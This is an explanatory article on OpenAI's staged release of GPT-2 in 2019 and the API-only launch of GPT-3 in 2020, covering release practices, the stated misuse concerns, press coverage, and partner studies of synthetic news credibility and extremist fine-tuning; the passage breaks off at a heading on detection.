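# OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and API-only launch of GPT-3, 2019–2020

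## What does it mean to release a language model, and what was usual before 2019?

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, which are programs trained to predict the next piece of text. The American AI developer OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, citing possible misuse. It published the model in four sizes, smallest first, and released the largest that November. In June 2020 it launched GPT-3, a much larger successor, only as a commercial service that customers reach over the internet, and it never published the model itself. Before these two decisions, researchers had commonly given such models away, and the change started a long argument about who should hold powerful AI systems.

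### Prediction, parameters and weights

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each word (or, often, fragment of a word) that could follow. To write, it picks one of the more likely words, adds it to the text and predicts again. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, according to its 2019 announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications*. The training text was 40 gigabytes from 8 million web pages, which OpenAI collected by following links that users of the forum site Reddit had posted and others had voted up.

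During training, the model predicts the next word in a text, and the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The program then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to lower the penalty and moves on to more text. These numbers are called parameters, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. The full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. The weights are the file that holds their final values. At four bytes per parameter, GPT-2's weights take up about six gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

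A model that predicts the next word can do more than write. When OpenAI presented the first GPT in 2018, it described using the model to judge film reviews by adding the word "very" after a sentence from the review and checking whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability as the next word. This was right about 80% of the time, though nobody had trained the model to classify reviews. A developer who releases a model file therefore releases many abilities, possibly including some it doesn't know about.

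Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of text, to change its style or its task. It takes much less computing than the original training. The first GPT took a month to train on eight GPUs, the graphics chips that most AI developers use, while fine-tuning it for a new task was very quick. OpenAI reported that GPT-2, after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, could write new reviews for a given star rating and type of product. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model on text of their own choosing, and the developer cannot stop them.

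### Why nobody can recall published weights

An API, or application programming interface, lets people use a model without receiving the file. The customer's software sends text to the developer's servers, which run the model and send back the generated text. Because every request passes through its servers, the developer can keep records, limit the number of requests, refuse some of them or close a customer's account.

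Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control access to them. Deleting the original file does not affect the copies other people have made, and those copies run without any connection to the developer. OpenAI (2020) gave this as one of its reasons for selling GPT-3 as a service, writing that access to an open model "cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

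OpenAI (2024) gave a later example of this difference in a submission to a US government consultation on open weights. It said it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, OpenAI argued, the same groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company. OpenAI was defending its own business practice, and a group that loses one account can look for another model, but the technical point is still correct.

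Neither kind of control is absolute. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that ran the consultation, notes that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects whether a legal demand to take them down can work. Such a demand is harder to enforce against a six-gigabyte file on a private computer. An API cannot take back text it has already returned, and the weights behind it can leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*).

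### The parts of a release and the levels of access

"Releasing a model" can mean several things. A developer may publish a paper describing the work, the code that trains the model, the much simpler code that generates text from a trained model, the training data, or the weights. It may also publish none of these and only let people use the model.

With a good paper and enough money, another group can replicate a model by training a comparable one, and training code makes this easier. The data lets outsiders look for biases or private information. The weights let them use the model without paying to train one. Irene Solaiman, who worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI before joining the AI company Hugging Face, sorts these parts by their most direct use: access to the model, material for analysing its risks, and material for replicating it. The categories overlap because training data is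 useful for both risk analysis and replication.

In February 2019, OpenAI published GPT-2's technical paper, the code for generating text and the smallest model, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the larger models.

Solaiman also arranges whole systems along a scale of six levels, according to how their developers first released them.

| Level of access | What outsiders get | Example |
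|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No use of the system, and at most an announcement that it exists | Gopher, a language model from Google's sister company DeepMind |
| Gradual or staged | A series of releases over time, with study of the risks in between | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Simple use through a website or chat window on the developer's servers | ChatGPT |
| API | Use from the customer's own software, sometimes including fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
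| Downloadable | The weights, while other parts such as the training data may stay private | OPT-175B, a language model from Meta |
| Fully open | Every part, including data and code | BLOOM, a language model from BigScience, a community of over 1,000 researchers |

The "staged" level describes timing, while the other five levels on the scale describe what people can do with a model. GPT-2 is therefore listed as a staged release even though anyone can now download it. Developers who offer a hosted, API or downloadable model also choose whether to open it to everyone or admit only approved applicants, which Solaiman calls gating. Gating makes a downloadable model harder to get, but Solaiman considers it unreliable because an approved user can pass the file on.

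People often call any downloadable model "open source", but "open weights" is more exact because it doesn't imply that the data or code were also released.

### Practice before GPT-2

In 2018 the best-known language models were near the open end of this scale. OpenAI published both the code and the weights of the first GPT in June of that year. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, lists the repository under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter the contents. OpenAI said it released the model to spare others the expense of training, which took a month but had to be done only once.

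Google did the same with BERT in November 2018. BERT learns by predicting hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. This makes it good at classifying text and answering questions, but poorly suited to writing long passages. In *Open Sourcing BERT*, Devlin and Chang (2018) explained that most language tasks had only a few thousand to a few hundred thousand human-labelled examples, too few for modern methods to perform at their best. Training a model on plain text first made up for the shortage. They wrote that anyone in the world could now train a leading question-answering system in about 30 minutes on one of Google's cloud processors, or in a few hours on a single GPU. They expected most researchers using BERT would never need to repeat the original training.

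Releasing a model openly also benefited its developers. In later lecture slides, Devlin named BERT's open-source release, with its clear documentation and ready-to-run examples, as one reason for the model's success.

Devlin and Chang did not discuss misuse in their announcement, but OpenAI did three months later, and size alone cannot explain why. The larger BERT had 340 million parameters, about as many as the second-smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI held back until May 2019. GPT-2 was new because it could write whole paragraphs of coherent text on a subject the user chose.

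### OpenAI's founding promise and its Charter

OpenAI had given people particular reason to expect openness. It began on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges, and described itself in its founding post as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). It promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as "papers, blog posts, or code", and to share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) quoted the passage the same day and contrasted it with research that companies publish but direct according to their commercial interests.

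OpenAI's 2015 post committed it to less than is often assumed. The post encouraged researchers to publish but did not bind the organisation, and its list of papers, posts and code did not include trained models. However, OpenAI also wrote in the post that it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", and a reader at the time could reasonably have taken that to include the models.

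In 2018 OpenAI dropped a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" from its mission statement, according to Simon Willison, a programmer who compared successive versions. That spring it also adopted a Charter, a statement of its principles. Jack Clark (2018) of OpenAI described the Charter to the US House of Representatives on 18 April as recently published. In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research at the time, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

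OpenAI announced this change about ten months before GPT-2, and quoted the sentence from its Charter when it withheld the model. The Charter did not specify what kind of danger would justify withholding work, who would judge that danger, or what would replace publication.

### What *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* proposed

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018), published shortly before the Charter, discussed what might replace publication. The paper, which had 26 authors, surveyed how criminals, propagandists and governments could abuse AI over the following five years. Three of the authors worked at OpenAI, and the lead author, Miles Brundage, later joined the company and helped run the GPT-2 release.

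They described a field whose norms strongly favoured openness, and where researchers who held back results usually did so over intellectual property, for instance for fear that a rival would publish first. They asked whether security could also justify withholding or delaying a result. Computer security offered a precedent, since researchers who find a dangerous flaw often keep it quiet until the software's maker has had time to fix it.

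Brundage and colleagues proposed several arrangements for study. Researchers could assess the risks of a result before publishing it, then decide how much to reveal, from a rough description to source code, trained models and tutorials. The less they revealed, the more skill and computing power anyone would need to reproduce the work, including legitimate users. Researchers could also share sensitive work only with organisations that met standards of security and ethics. OpenAI took much the same approach in its GPT-2 agreements with outside research partners.

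The paper also described centrally controlled access, under the heading "central access licensing models". Users would reach a capability through remote data centres, under terms and conditions, and would never receive the underlying code. Companies already sold image recognition and sentiment analysis this way. The paper suggested that this commercial arrangement might also serve as a security measure, because a provider could limit the speed of use, which would make some large-scale abuse impractical, and could take legal action against customers who broke the terms. GPT-3's API, which opened 28 months after the paper was published, has the same basic design.

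The paper proposed the idea as a subject for research and listed its weaknesses. Well-meaning researchers, as well as bad actors, would be unable to examine the technology. An attacker might reconstruct a model by sending it enough queries, which is known as model extraction. A few organisations would control the technology, and some participants at the workshop behind the paper thought such concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI. The scheme also depends on a technical lead, because it protects little once outsiders can build the same capability themselves. More generally, according to the paper, limiting the spread of code was unlikely to fully prevent misuse, given imperfect compliance and the risk of espionage.

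They also warned that developers should not use fears of misuse as an excuse for secrecy "when the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness", and said that those who adopted new restrictions should explain their reasons publicly so that others could examine them. Three OpenAI employees had endorsed this standard, so critics could later hold the company to it.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

While it was releasing GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for its models, and Microsoft made an initial investment of $1 billion, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University. In May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built for OpenAI's exclusive use, and the GPT-3 paper followed less than two weeks later, according to the technology site TechTalks.

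Accounts of GPT-2 differ on the sizes of the smaller models, which OpenAI first gave as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. The figures below are the later ones from OpenAI's final report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The exact date of the last stage comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019).

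| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, publishes the 124-million-parameter model and withholds the three larger ones | OpenAI |
| May 2019 | OpenAI publishes the 355-million model and a collection of text generated by all four sizes | Solaiman and colleagues |
| August 2019 | OpenAI publishes the 774-million model, a first report and a model legal agreement for sharing with partners | OpenAI |
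| 5 November 2019 | OpenAI publishes the full 1.5-billion model | The Next Web |
| May 2020 | Microsoft announces the supercomputer, and the GPT-3 paper follows within two weeks | TechTalks |
| 11 June 2020 | OpenAI opens its API, running GPT-3, to selected customers and researchers | OpenAI |
| 18 September 2020 | OpenAI updates its public account of the API, which describes a compulsory review before a customer's application goes live | OpenAI |

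## Why did OpenAI hold back the full GPT-2 model in February 2019?

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text cheaply and in bulk. It had no evidence that the model had caused such harm, and admitted it was unsure about the decision. Some of its staff also wanted to set a precedent for handling the stronger models they expected within a few years. Many headline writers reduced this to the claim that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release.

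### What GPT-2 could do

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes of training text, both more than ten times the figures for the first GPT. OpenAI said the text came from 8 million web pages, but some reports gave a larger number. MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) gave 45 million, the number of links OpenAI collected before removing duplicates and cleaning the text.

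OpenAI did not train GPT-2 for particular tasks such as translation or answering questions. To test it on a task, OpenAI worded each input so that the answer would be a natural continuation, as it had when testing the first GPT on film reviews. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe one such test in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2. On CoQA, a set of questions about short documents, GPT-2 matched or beat three of the four systems they compared it with, without using CoQA's more than 127,000 training examples.

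GPT-2 could translate a little French. James Vincent reported in The Verge article *OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders* (2019) that its training pages were mostly English, but some happened to quote a French phrase and explain it. OpenAI's research director, Dario Amodei, told him the result was "nowhere near as good as specialized translation systems".

OpenAI also published scores on standard language tests, again without training the model on any of them:

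| Test | Task | GPT-2 | Previous record | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, accuracy | Predict the last word of a passage | 63.24% | 59.23% | 95% or more |
| LAMBADA, perplexity (lower is better) | The same | 8.6 | 99 | About 1–2 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 70.70% | 63.7% | 92% or more |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | Choose the noun missing from a story | 93.30% | 85.7% | 96% |

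Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions are. GPT-2's score of 8.6 means that its predictions of the last word were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 8.6 equally likely words. The previous best model scored 99.

The Winograd result looked like progress towards common sense. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a reader has to know something about lions to tell who "they" are. GPT-2's answer was whichever of "the lions" and "the zebras" made the sentence more probable when it replaced "they". But "lions" and "predators" often appear near each other in ordinary text, so a model can get this right from word associations alone. In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) describes how researchers at the Allen Institute for AI later wrote new items without such giveaways. GPT-2's score fell to 51%, about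 the same as random guessing.

OpenAI withheld the full model because of how well it wrote; its test scores had little to do with the decision. Given two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued with a news story that included a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. OpenAI acknowledged that it had hand-picked its published samples and that getting a good one usually took a few tries. On subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, OpenAI estimated that about half the samples were reasonable. The model did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes repeated itself, changed topic abruptly or described fires burning under water. When MIT Technology Review tried it, much of the output was superficially coherent gibberish or seemed copied from news sites.

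### What OpenAI published and what it kept

OpenAI published only the technical paper, the smallest of the four models and its sampling code, which generates text. It withheld the three larger models' weights, the training code and the WebText dataset. The smallest model was about the same size as the first GPT, which had been public for eight months.

OpenAI wrote that it was not releasing the training code, but Toby Shevlane writes in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, his Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, that the public files included some of the code needed for training. Both statements can be true because running a model and training it both require code that defines the model's structure.

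OpenAI released the small model under a standard open-source licence, with an added request to use GPT-2 "responsibly" and label its output. It did not define "responsibly", and Shevlane knows of no attempt to enforce the wording. An OpenAI employee told him in 2021 that the company had considered using licences to prevent misuse, but that in practice nobody could enforce them worldwide, for example against an authoritarian government.

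OpenAI had presented GPT-2 as research, but, as Mitchell points out, other scientists could not verify the published results without the data and the withheld weights of the larger models. In February, OpenAI gave no date for releasing those models and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It did not describe the plan as a "staged release" until May.

### The argument in the announcement

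Seven people signed the announcement: Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Ilya Sutskever. Radford, Wu, Dario Amodei and Sutskever also co-wrote the technical paper, while Clark and Brundage worked on policy. In 2021 Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

They began from the observation that language models were becoming easier to steer towards "scalable, customized, coherent text generation". This could lead to better writing assistants, chatbots, translation and speech recognition. It could also help people to:

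- generate misleading news articles
- impersonate others online
- automate abusive or fake posts on social media
- automate spam and phishing, which means tricking people into giving away passwords or other private details

People could already do all of these things by hand, but OpenAI wrote that technology was making it cheaper to produce fake content and run disinformation campaigns. It inferred this from GPT-2 and earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video. Political groups were already using fake accounts and organised teams of trolls, and OpenAI worried about what they might do with better tools.

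OpenAI did not estimate how much cheaper such campaigns would become, but a test by The Guardian gives some idea. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator*, Guardian reporter Alex Hern got a readable fake news article from the model in 15 seconds. If half of such attempts were usable, as OpenAI estimated for familiar subjects, a propagandist would get a usable article about every 30 seconds. The model would have reduced the labour, but someone would still have to read the output and throw away the bad half.

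OpenAI wrote that the techniques behind GPT-2 were so central to AI research that controlling work in this area would slow the whole field. It could still choose what to release. It quoted its Charter and noted that researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long debated how to publish work that others could misuse. It wanted GPT-2 to serve as a case study for a similar debate in AI.

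The comparison with computer security is only partly apt, because a software maker can fix a flaw before researchers publish it, while a text generator has no equivalent fix. OpenAI could only hope for slower changes, such as more sceptical readers and better countermeasures, and could not say when these would be enough for it to release the model.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and publish the result, but argued that withholding the model would limit how many groups could do so at first and give researchers more time to discuss the consequences. It also suggested that governments monitor the spread and effects of such systems to provide better evidence for later decisions.

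That evidence was limited in February. OpenAI showed that GPT-2 could write plausible fake news, but did not test whether readers believed the fake news or whether propagandists wanted such a tool. Solaiman and colleagues later acknowledged that OpenAI had been "unsure about how to best characterize such risks" when it made the announcement.

### What OpenAI's staff said about their reasons

Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told reporters that he worried mainly about what would come after GPT-2. He told MIT Technology Review that staff had found it easy to generate "malicious-esque content". He thought the technology could be used for disinformation or propaganda if it matured, which he expected to take "one or two years". He told Vincent that language models were less mature than deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos of real people), but close enough to justify caution. OpenAI's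 researchers also admitted to Vincent that they did not fully know what GPT-2 had learned to do.

Shevlane interviewed OpenAI employees anonymously between 2019 and 2021. A senior employee, whom he calls Cameron, recalled that colleagues and others who tried the model during 2018 were unsure whether "deep fakes for text" were a concern. Some urged OpenAI not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. The model kept improving with training. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit and sent samples to colleagues, who became more alarmed.

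Cameron also gave a reason to withhold GPT-2 even if it was not very harmful. He said the decision was partly "a symbolic thing", a chance to break with the habit of releasing everything. He argued that progress was fast, and that if researchers didn't start changing their publication norms while the danger still seemed slight, they would not be ready in five years, when it mattered. A second employee confirmed that there was "some symbolism" in the decision.

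Google's work added some urgency. In late January 2019 its researchers published a blog post on Transformer-XL, a related language model design, and mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting possible use. Cameron and others at OpenAI expected Google to release such work in the usual way. If Google did so first, OpenAI would have little reason to hold back the same capability and would lose the chance to shape the discussion. OpenAI announced GPT-2 about two weeks after the blog post.

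These recollections, some from more than a year later, come from people with an interest in how others saw the decision. But they agree with the announcement, in which OpenAI also described an experiment that looked ahead to later systems. The recollections suggest that the staff took the risk of misuse seriously, and that wanting to set an example and to speak before Google affected how and when they acted.

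OpenAI later described its motives differently. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, it could prepare only by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and it gave GPT-2 as an example. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage, who had since left the company, rejected this account and said that no part of the GPT-2 decision had rested on expecting a sudden leap.

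The 2019 evidence mostly supports Brundage. The announcement was about spam, impersonation and propaganda, with no mention of a sudden leap to general intelligence. OpenAI is right that the decision was partly practice for more powerful systems, but Cameron expected those systems to come from several years of rapid progress, which does not require a leap.

### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

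In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the trained GPT-2 model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", but it did not call the model "too dangerous to release".

The Next Web reported that OpenAI emailed selected journalists before the announcement under embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. OpenAI also gave several outlets, including The Verge and MIT Technology Review, temporary access to the model. Embargoes are common in science and technology news, and this one produced a burst of stories on 14 February. About half of the email was about GPT-2 and the other half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general. The Next Web attributed much of the confusion to this combination.

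Many of the articles were careful. Vincent wrote that GPT-2's text was usually easy to identify as machine-made, and MIT Technology Review quoted Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, as saying that people could easily make fake news without AI. The headlines were often less careful. Wired's headline was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", according to a blog post by the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, which Zeus News reproduced. Lipton, writing within days of the announcement, said that nearly every news site had already run some version of the story.

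Other outlets attributed the judgement to OpenAI. Gizmodo presented the words "That's Too Dangerous to Release" in its headline as the company's own claim. It also reported that the researchers had decided to "pump the brakes on the research", but OpenAI had restricted only the release. OpenAI's vice-president of engineering, David Luan, told Vincent that the next step was to feed GPT-2 more data. The Hustle ran a similar headline, *OpenAI says its new robo-writer is too dangerous for public release*. TechRadar headlined its article *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*, but wrote more mildly in the opening sentence that the system "could be dangerous in the wrong hands".

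According to The Next Web, OpenAI tried to clarify that it had not meant journalists to think it knew GPT-2 was dangerous. It was not sure the model was safe, and it was concerned about text generators in general. This was a much weaker claim than the one in the headlines, but some critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity because it had briefed reporters before most researchers had seen the model.

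The phrase persisted despite the correction. When OpenAI published the full model in November, the technology news site Slashdot linked to The Verge's story under the headline *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous to Share*, which again attributed the words to the company. Mitchell, writing the same month, called an earlier headline of this kind "overwrought". She had also given the 774-million-parameter model the false statement that vaccines cause autism. After several tries, it produced a fluent passage supporting the claim, with links to two real scientific papers that had nothing to do with vaccines or autism. She wrote that she began to understand why OpenAI had hesitated.

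## How did the staged release work, and what did it find?

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and used the time between releases to study how people might misuse the larger ones. Outside researchers found that readers often believed news stories written by the model and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI saw people discussing misuse online but found nobody building tools for it. It released the full model in November 2019. By then it had much better evidence about misuse than in February, but it still could not tell whether the delay had prevented any harm.

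### The four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters. In a May update to its original announcement, it explained its plan for a staged release, in which it would publish the models gradually so that people could examine each one, discuss its implications and see its effects before the next came out. Larger versions generally wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI hoped that experience with the small ones would guide its decisions about the large ones.

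The second model, with 355 million parameters, came out with the May update. OpenAI said it had considered:

- how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model
- how much work a person still had to do to produce the text
- how soon other groups were likely to replicate the model and publish it
- how people were using the small model, including experts' guesses about uses that OpenAI could not see
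- proofs of concept, such as its own generator of Amazon reviews
- how much demand there was for beneficial uses
- advice from experts and from people the release might affect

OpenAI thought the 355-million-parameter model was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full one, and believed many groups could already train something similar. It admitted it was still uncertain about some of these factors and did not explain how it had weighed them, so outsiders could not tell what finding would have stopped the release.

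In May, OpenAI also published about 250,000 samples of GPT-2's writing for each combination of model size and generation setting, so researchers could study the full model's output six months before they could run the model. OpenAI later said in GPT-2's code repository that the lower parameter counts it had first given for the smaller models "were wrong due to an error".

In August 2019 OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model, along with a first report on the project and a legal agreement that other developers could copy. It planned to publish the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the new model changed its mind. In the post announcing these plans, OpenAI wrote that it had become "generally more cautious about releasing language models" because of research on how convincing synthetic text could be.

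OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Other developers had published larger language models since August, which weakened the case for holding GPT-2 back, but OpenAI kept to its plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. It also published a program for detecting text generated by GPT-2 and a model card, a short document that describes a model's uses and known problems.

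### How partner access worked

Between stages, OpenAI gave four research organisations access to models that the public could not yet use. Each had its own subject:

- Cornell University studied whether people believe disinformation written by a language model.
- The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon worked on "bias probes", which are inputs designed to bring out a model's prejudices.
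- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's writing after fine-tuning.

Some partners received the model itself under a non-commercial agreement, and OpenAI also offered a secure interface for generating text from the larger models. According to a summary by Solaiman and colleagues, partners under the agreement could use the model only for research that OpenAI had approved and could not pass it on. They had to report on their work every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. They could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. The agreement strictly limited OpenAI's liability but put no limit on the partner's.

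Giving partners the full model let outsiders look for dangers while OpenAI could still decide to withhold it. OpenAI chose the partners and had some control over what they published. The Cornell and Middlebury researchers were also co-authors of OpenAI's final report. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), the Cornell team's journal article on its experiments, had an OpenAI employee among its three authors. Sarah Kreps paid for the research from her own research funds, and the authors disclosed the arrangement with OpenAI. Their results are useful evidence, but not an independent audit of OpenAI's decision.

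Only the Cornell and Middlebury studies appeared as appendices to the November report. OpenAI studied bias mainly through its own preliminary tests, in which staff reviewed at least 100 continuations of each prompt. For example, GPT-2 usually described a "criminal" as male and tended to associate "God" with Christianity. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in gender, racial or religious bias between the two largest models.

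### Did readers believe GPT-2's news stories?

Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, and Miles McCain, founder of the non-profit Politiwatch, first tested stories they had picked by hand. They gave the three larger GPT-2 models the opening of a real New York Times article, had each model continue it 20 times, and kept the three or four most readable versions from each, as a propagandist would. Readers judged the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. They judged the two largest models' stories credible about 75% of the time, statistically similar to the result for real Times articles. In August OpenAI had quoted another result from the same researchers, in which 72% of one group found the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for the real ones.

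Hand-picked stories show what a model can do at its best, but someone running a large spam operation might not read every article, so Kreps and McCain repeated the test without human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, all from the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A simple program removed stray advertisements and similar clutter. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10.

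| Model | Hand-picked stories judged credible | Average score of unselected stories |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | About 66% | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | About 75% | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | About 75% | 6.91 |

The 355-million model scored significantly lower than the other two, but the difference between the two largest could easily have been chance.

Readers' comments help explain the high scores. Many noticed mistakes or missing sources but still found the story plausible enough to believe, though one objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected "fake news", but nobody wrote that a machine might be the author. The larger models improved mainly in accuracy, which mattered less to readers than whether a story was believable.

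People can also believe a story without being persuaded by it. Kreps and colleagues reported in their journal article, published a year after the full release, that reading the synthetic news did little to change people's views on foreign policy. This suggests a smaller threat, but propagandists do not always need to change minds. Kreps and McCain pointed out in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that Russia's Internet Research Agency had tried to deepen existing divisions during the 2016 US election. A text generator could also produce so much noise that people stop paying attention to the news.

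### Was the small last step a good reason to release the full model?

The average score rose by 0.65 points from the 355-million-parameter model to the 774-million one, but by only 0.19 from there to the full model, although each step roughly doubled the number of parameters. OpenAI wrote that the smaller second gain made it "more inclined to release" the full model. Anyone could already download the 774-million version, so withholding the full model would deny propagandists only a slight improvement.

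This argument is reasonable for news stories produced in bulk, because a propagandist who already had the 774-million-parameter model would have gained little from the upgrade, at least in how believable the average story was.

The result is weaker as evidence about misuse in general. All the unselected stories began from one sentence about one event, and the survey measured only how readers rated them. It did not test whether the full model was better at phishing, impersonation or holding a conversation, or gained more from fine-tuning. The survey was also small for detecting a difference of this size, and Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become statistically significant with more respondents.

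A propagandist who can pick the best stories will care less about average quality. The full model received top marks on all three questions from 19 of its 200 readers, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. Solaiman and colleagues took this as a sign that the full model's best stories were better, even though the two models' averages were similar. A difference of five readers is too small to prove that, but OpenAI had no strong evidence against it either.

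The argument also works only because OpenAI had already released the 774-million-parameter model. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter version. If a developer divides a release into enough steps, each can look harmless next to the one before, even when the total change is large. A developer could avoid this by also comparing each new model with the first one it released, or by setting a limit on risk beforehand. OpenAI did not publish such a limit.

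### Could extremists adapt the model?

The Middlebury researchers, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, tested a danger that the Cornell surveys did not cover. They collected writing from four extremist traditions (white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist) and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each. They gave all four copies the same neutral opening and compared the results.

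Each copy quickly picked up the vocabulary and concerns of its source material. The researchers had no direct way to measure ideology, so they looked for distinctive words and used software to sort the texts by topic. The resulting groups mostly matched the four ideologies. But the imitation was imperfect, and the white supremacist model sometimes produced arguments against Christianity, apparently because one of its source documents had quoted such arguments to rebut them.

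The study showed that GPT-2 could produce large amounts of text in an extremist style, but not that the text would persuade anyone or lead them to join a movement. The researchers planned a later survey to see whether experts and ordinary readers could tell the generated text from real extremist writing. They worried mainly about quantity, because extremist groups already try to take over discussions under popular videos and social media posts, where a comment need only be roughly relevant.

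Fine-tuning also made the text harder to detect. The researchers tested the detector built into Grover, a fake-news generator from another laboratory, and found that it missed most of the fine-tuned models' writing but almost never flagged human writing. So they argued that if it flagged even one or two per cent of a group's posts, investigators would have good reason to suspect that the group was using a language model.

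### Was anyone trying to misuse GPT-2?

OpenAI also looked for misuse directly. Its staff watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns, and consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues divided possible attackers into three tiers:

| Tier | Who they are | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
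| Low skill | People with few resources, acting out of ideology or curiosity | Talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical understanding |
| Moderate skill | Programmers who could build a product such as a spam tool | General-purpose chat bots for Reddit and Discord, but no clear sharing of malicious code |
| High skill | Well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-backed hackers | Very little that OpenAI could observe |

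Discussion of misuse had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted much of the discussion, and saw no sign that the people involved had the skills or plans to act, though a few had described explicit plans in public. In November, some people were still discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code or instructions for doing so. One reason may be that GPT-2 could not yet reliably produce convincing messages without a person checking them.

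These findings reassured OpenAI mainly about the two lower tiers. It acknowledged that skilled groups are difficult to observe and that it could not devote significant resources to fighting them. It also acknowledged that several governments had experimented with GPT-2, but it had no information about what they had learned. OpenAI's monitoring was therefore weakest for state-backed propagandists, who were potentially the greatest threat because they were the most likely to have both the money and the motive to use the model.

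OpenAI also couldn't measure the effect of the delay, because it had no way to know what would have happened if it had released the full model in February. It might have seen little misuse because the delay worked, because GPT-2 was less useful to propagandists than OpenAI had feared, or because the people misusing the model kept quiet.

OpenAI had more direct evidence of benefits. Programmers used GPT-2 to complete code, the writing-software company Grammarly tested it for correcting grammar, and other people built games and writing assistants with it. OpenAI took these uses as a reason to expect the larger models to be useful too.

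### How well could software detect GPT-2's writing?

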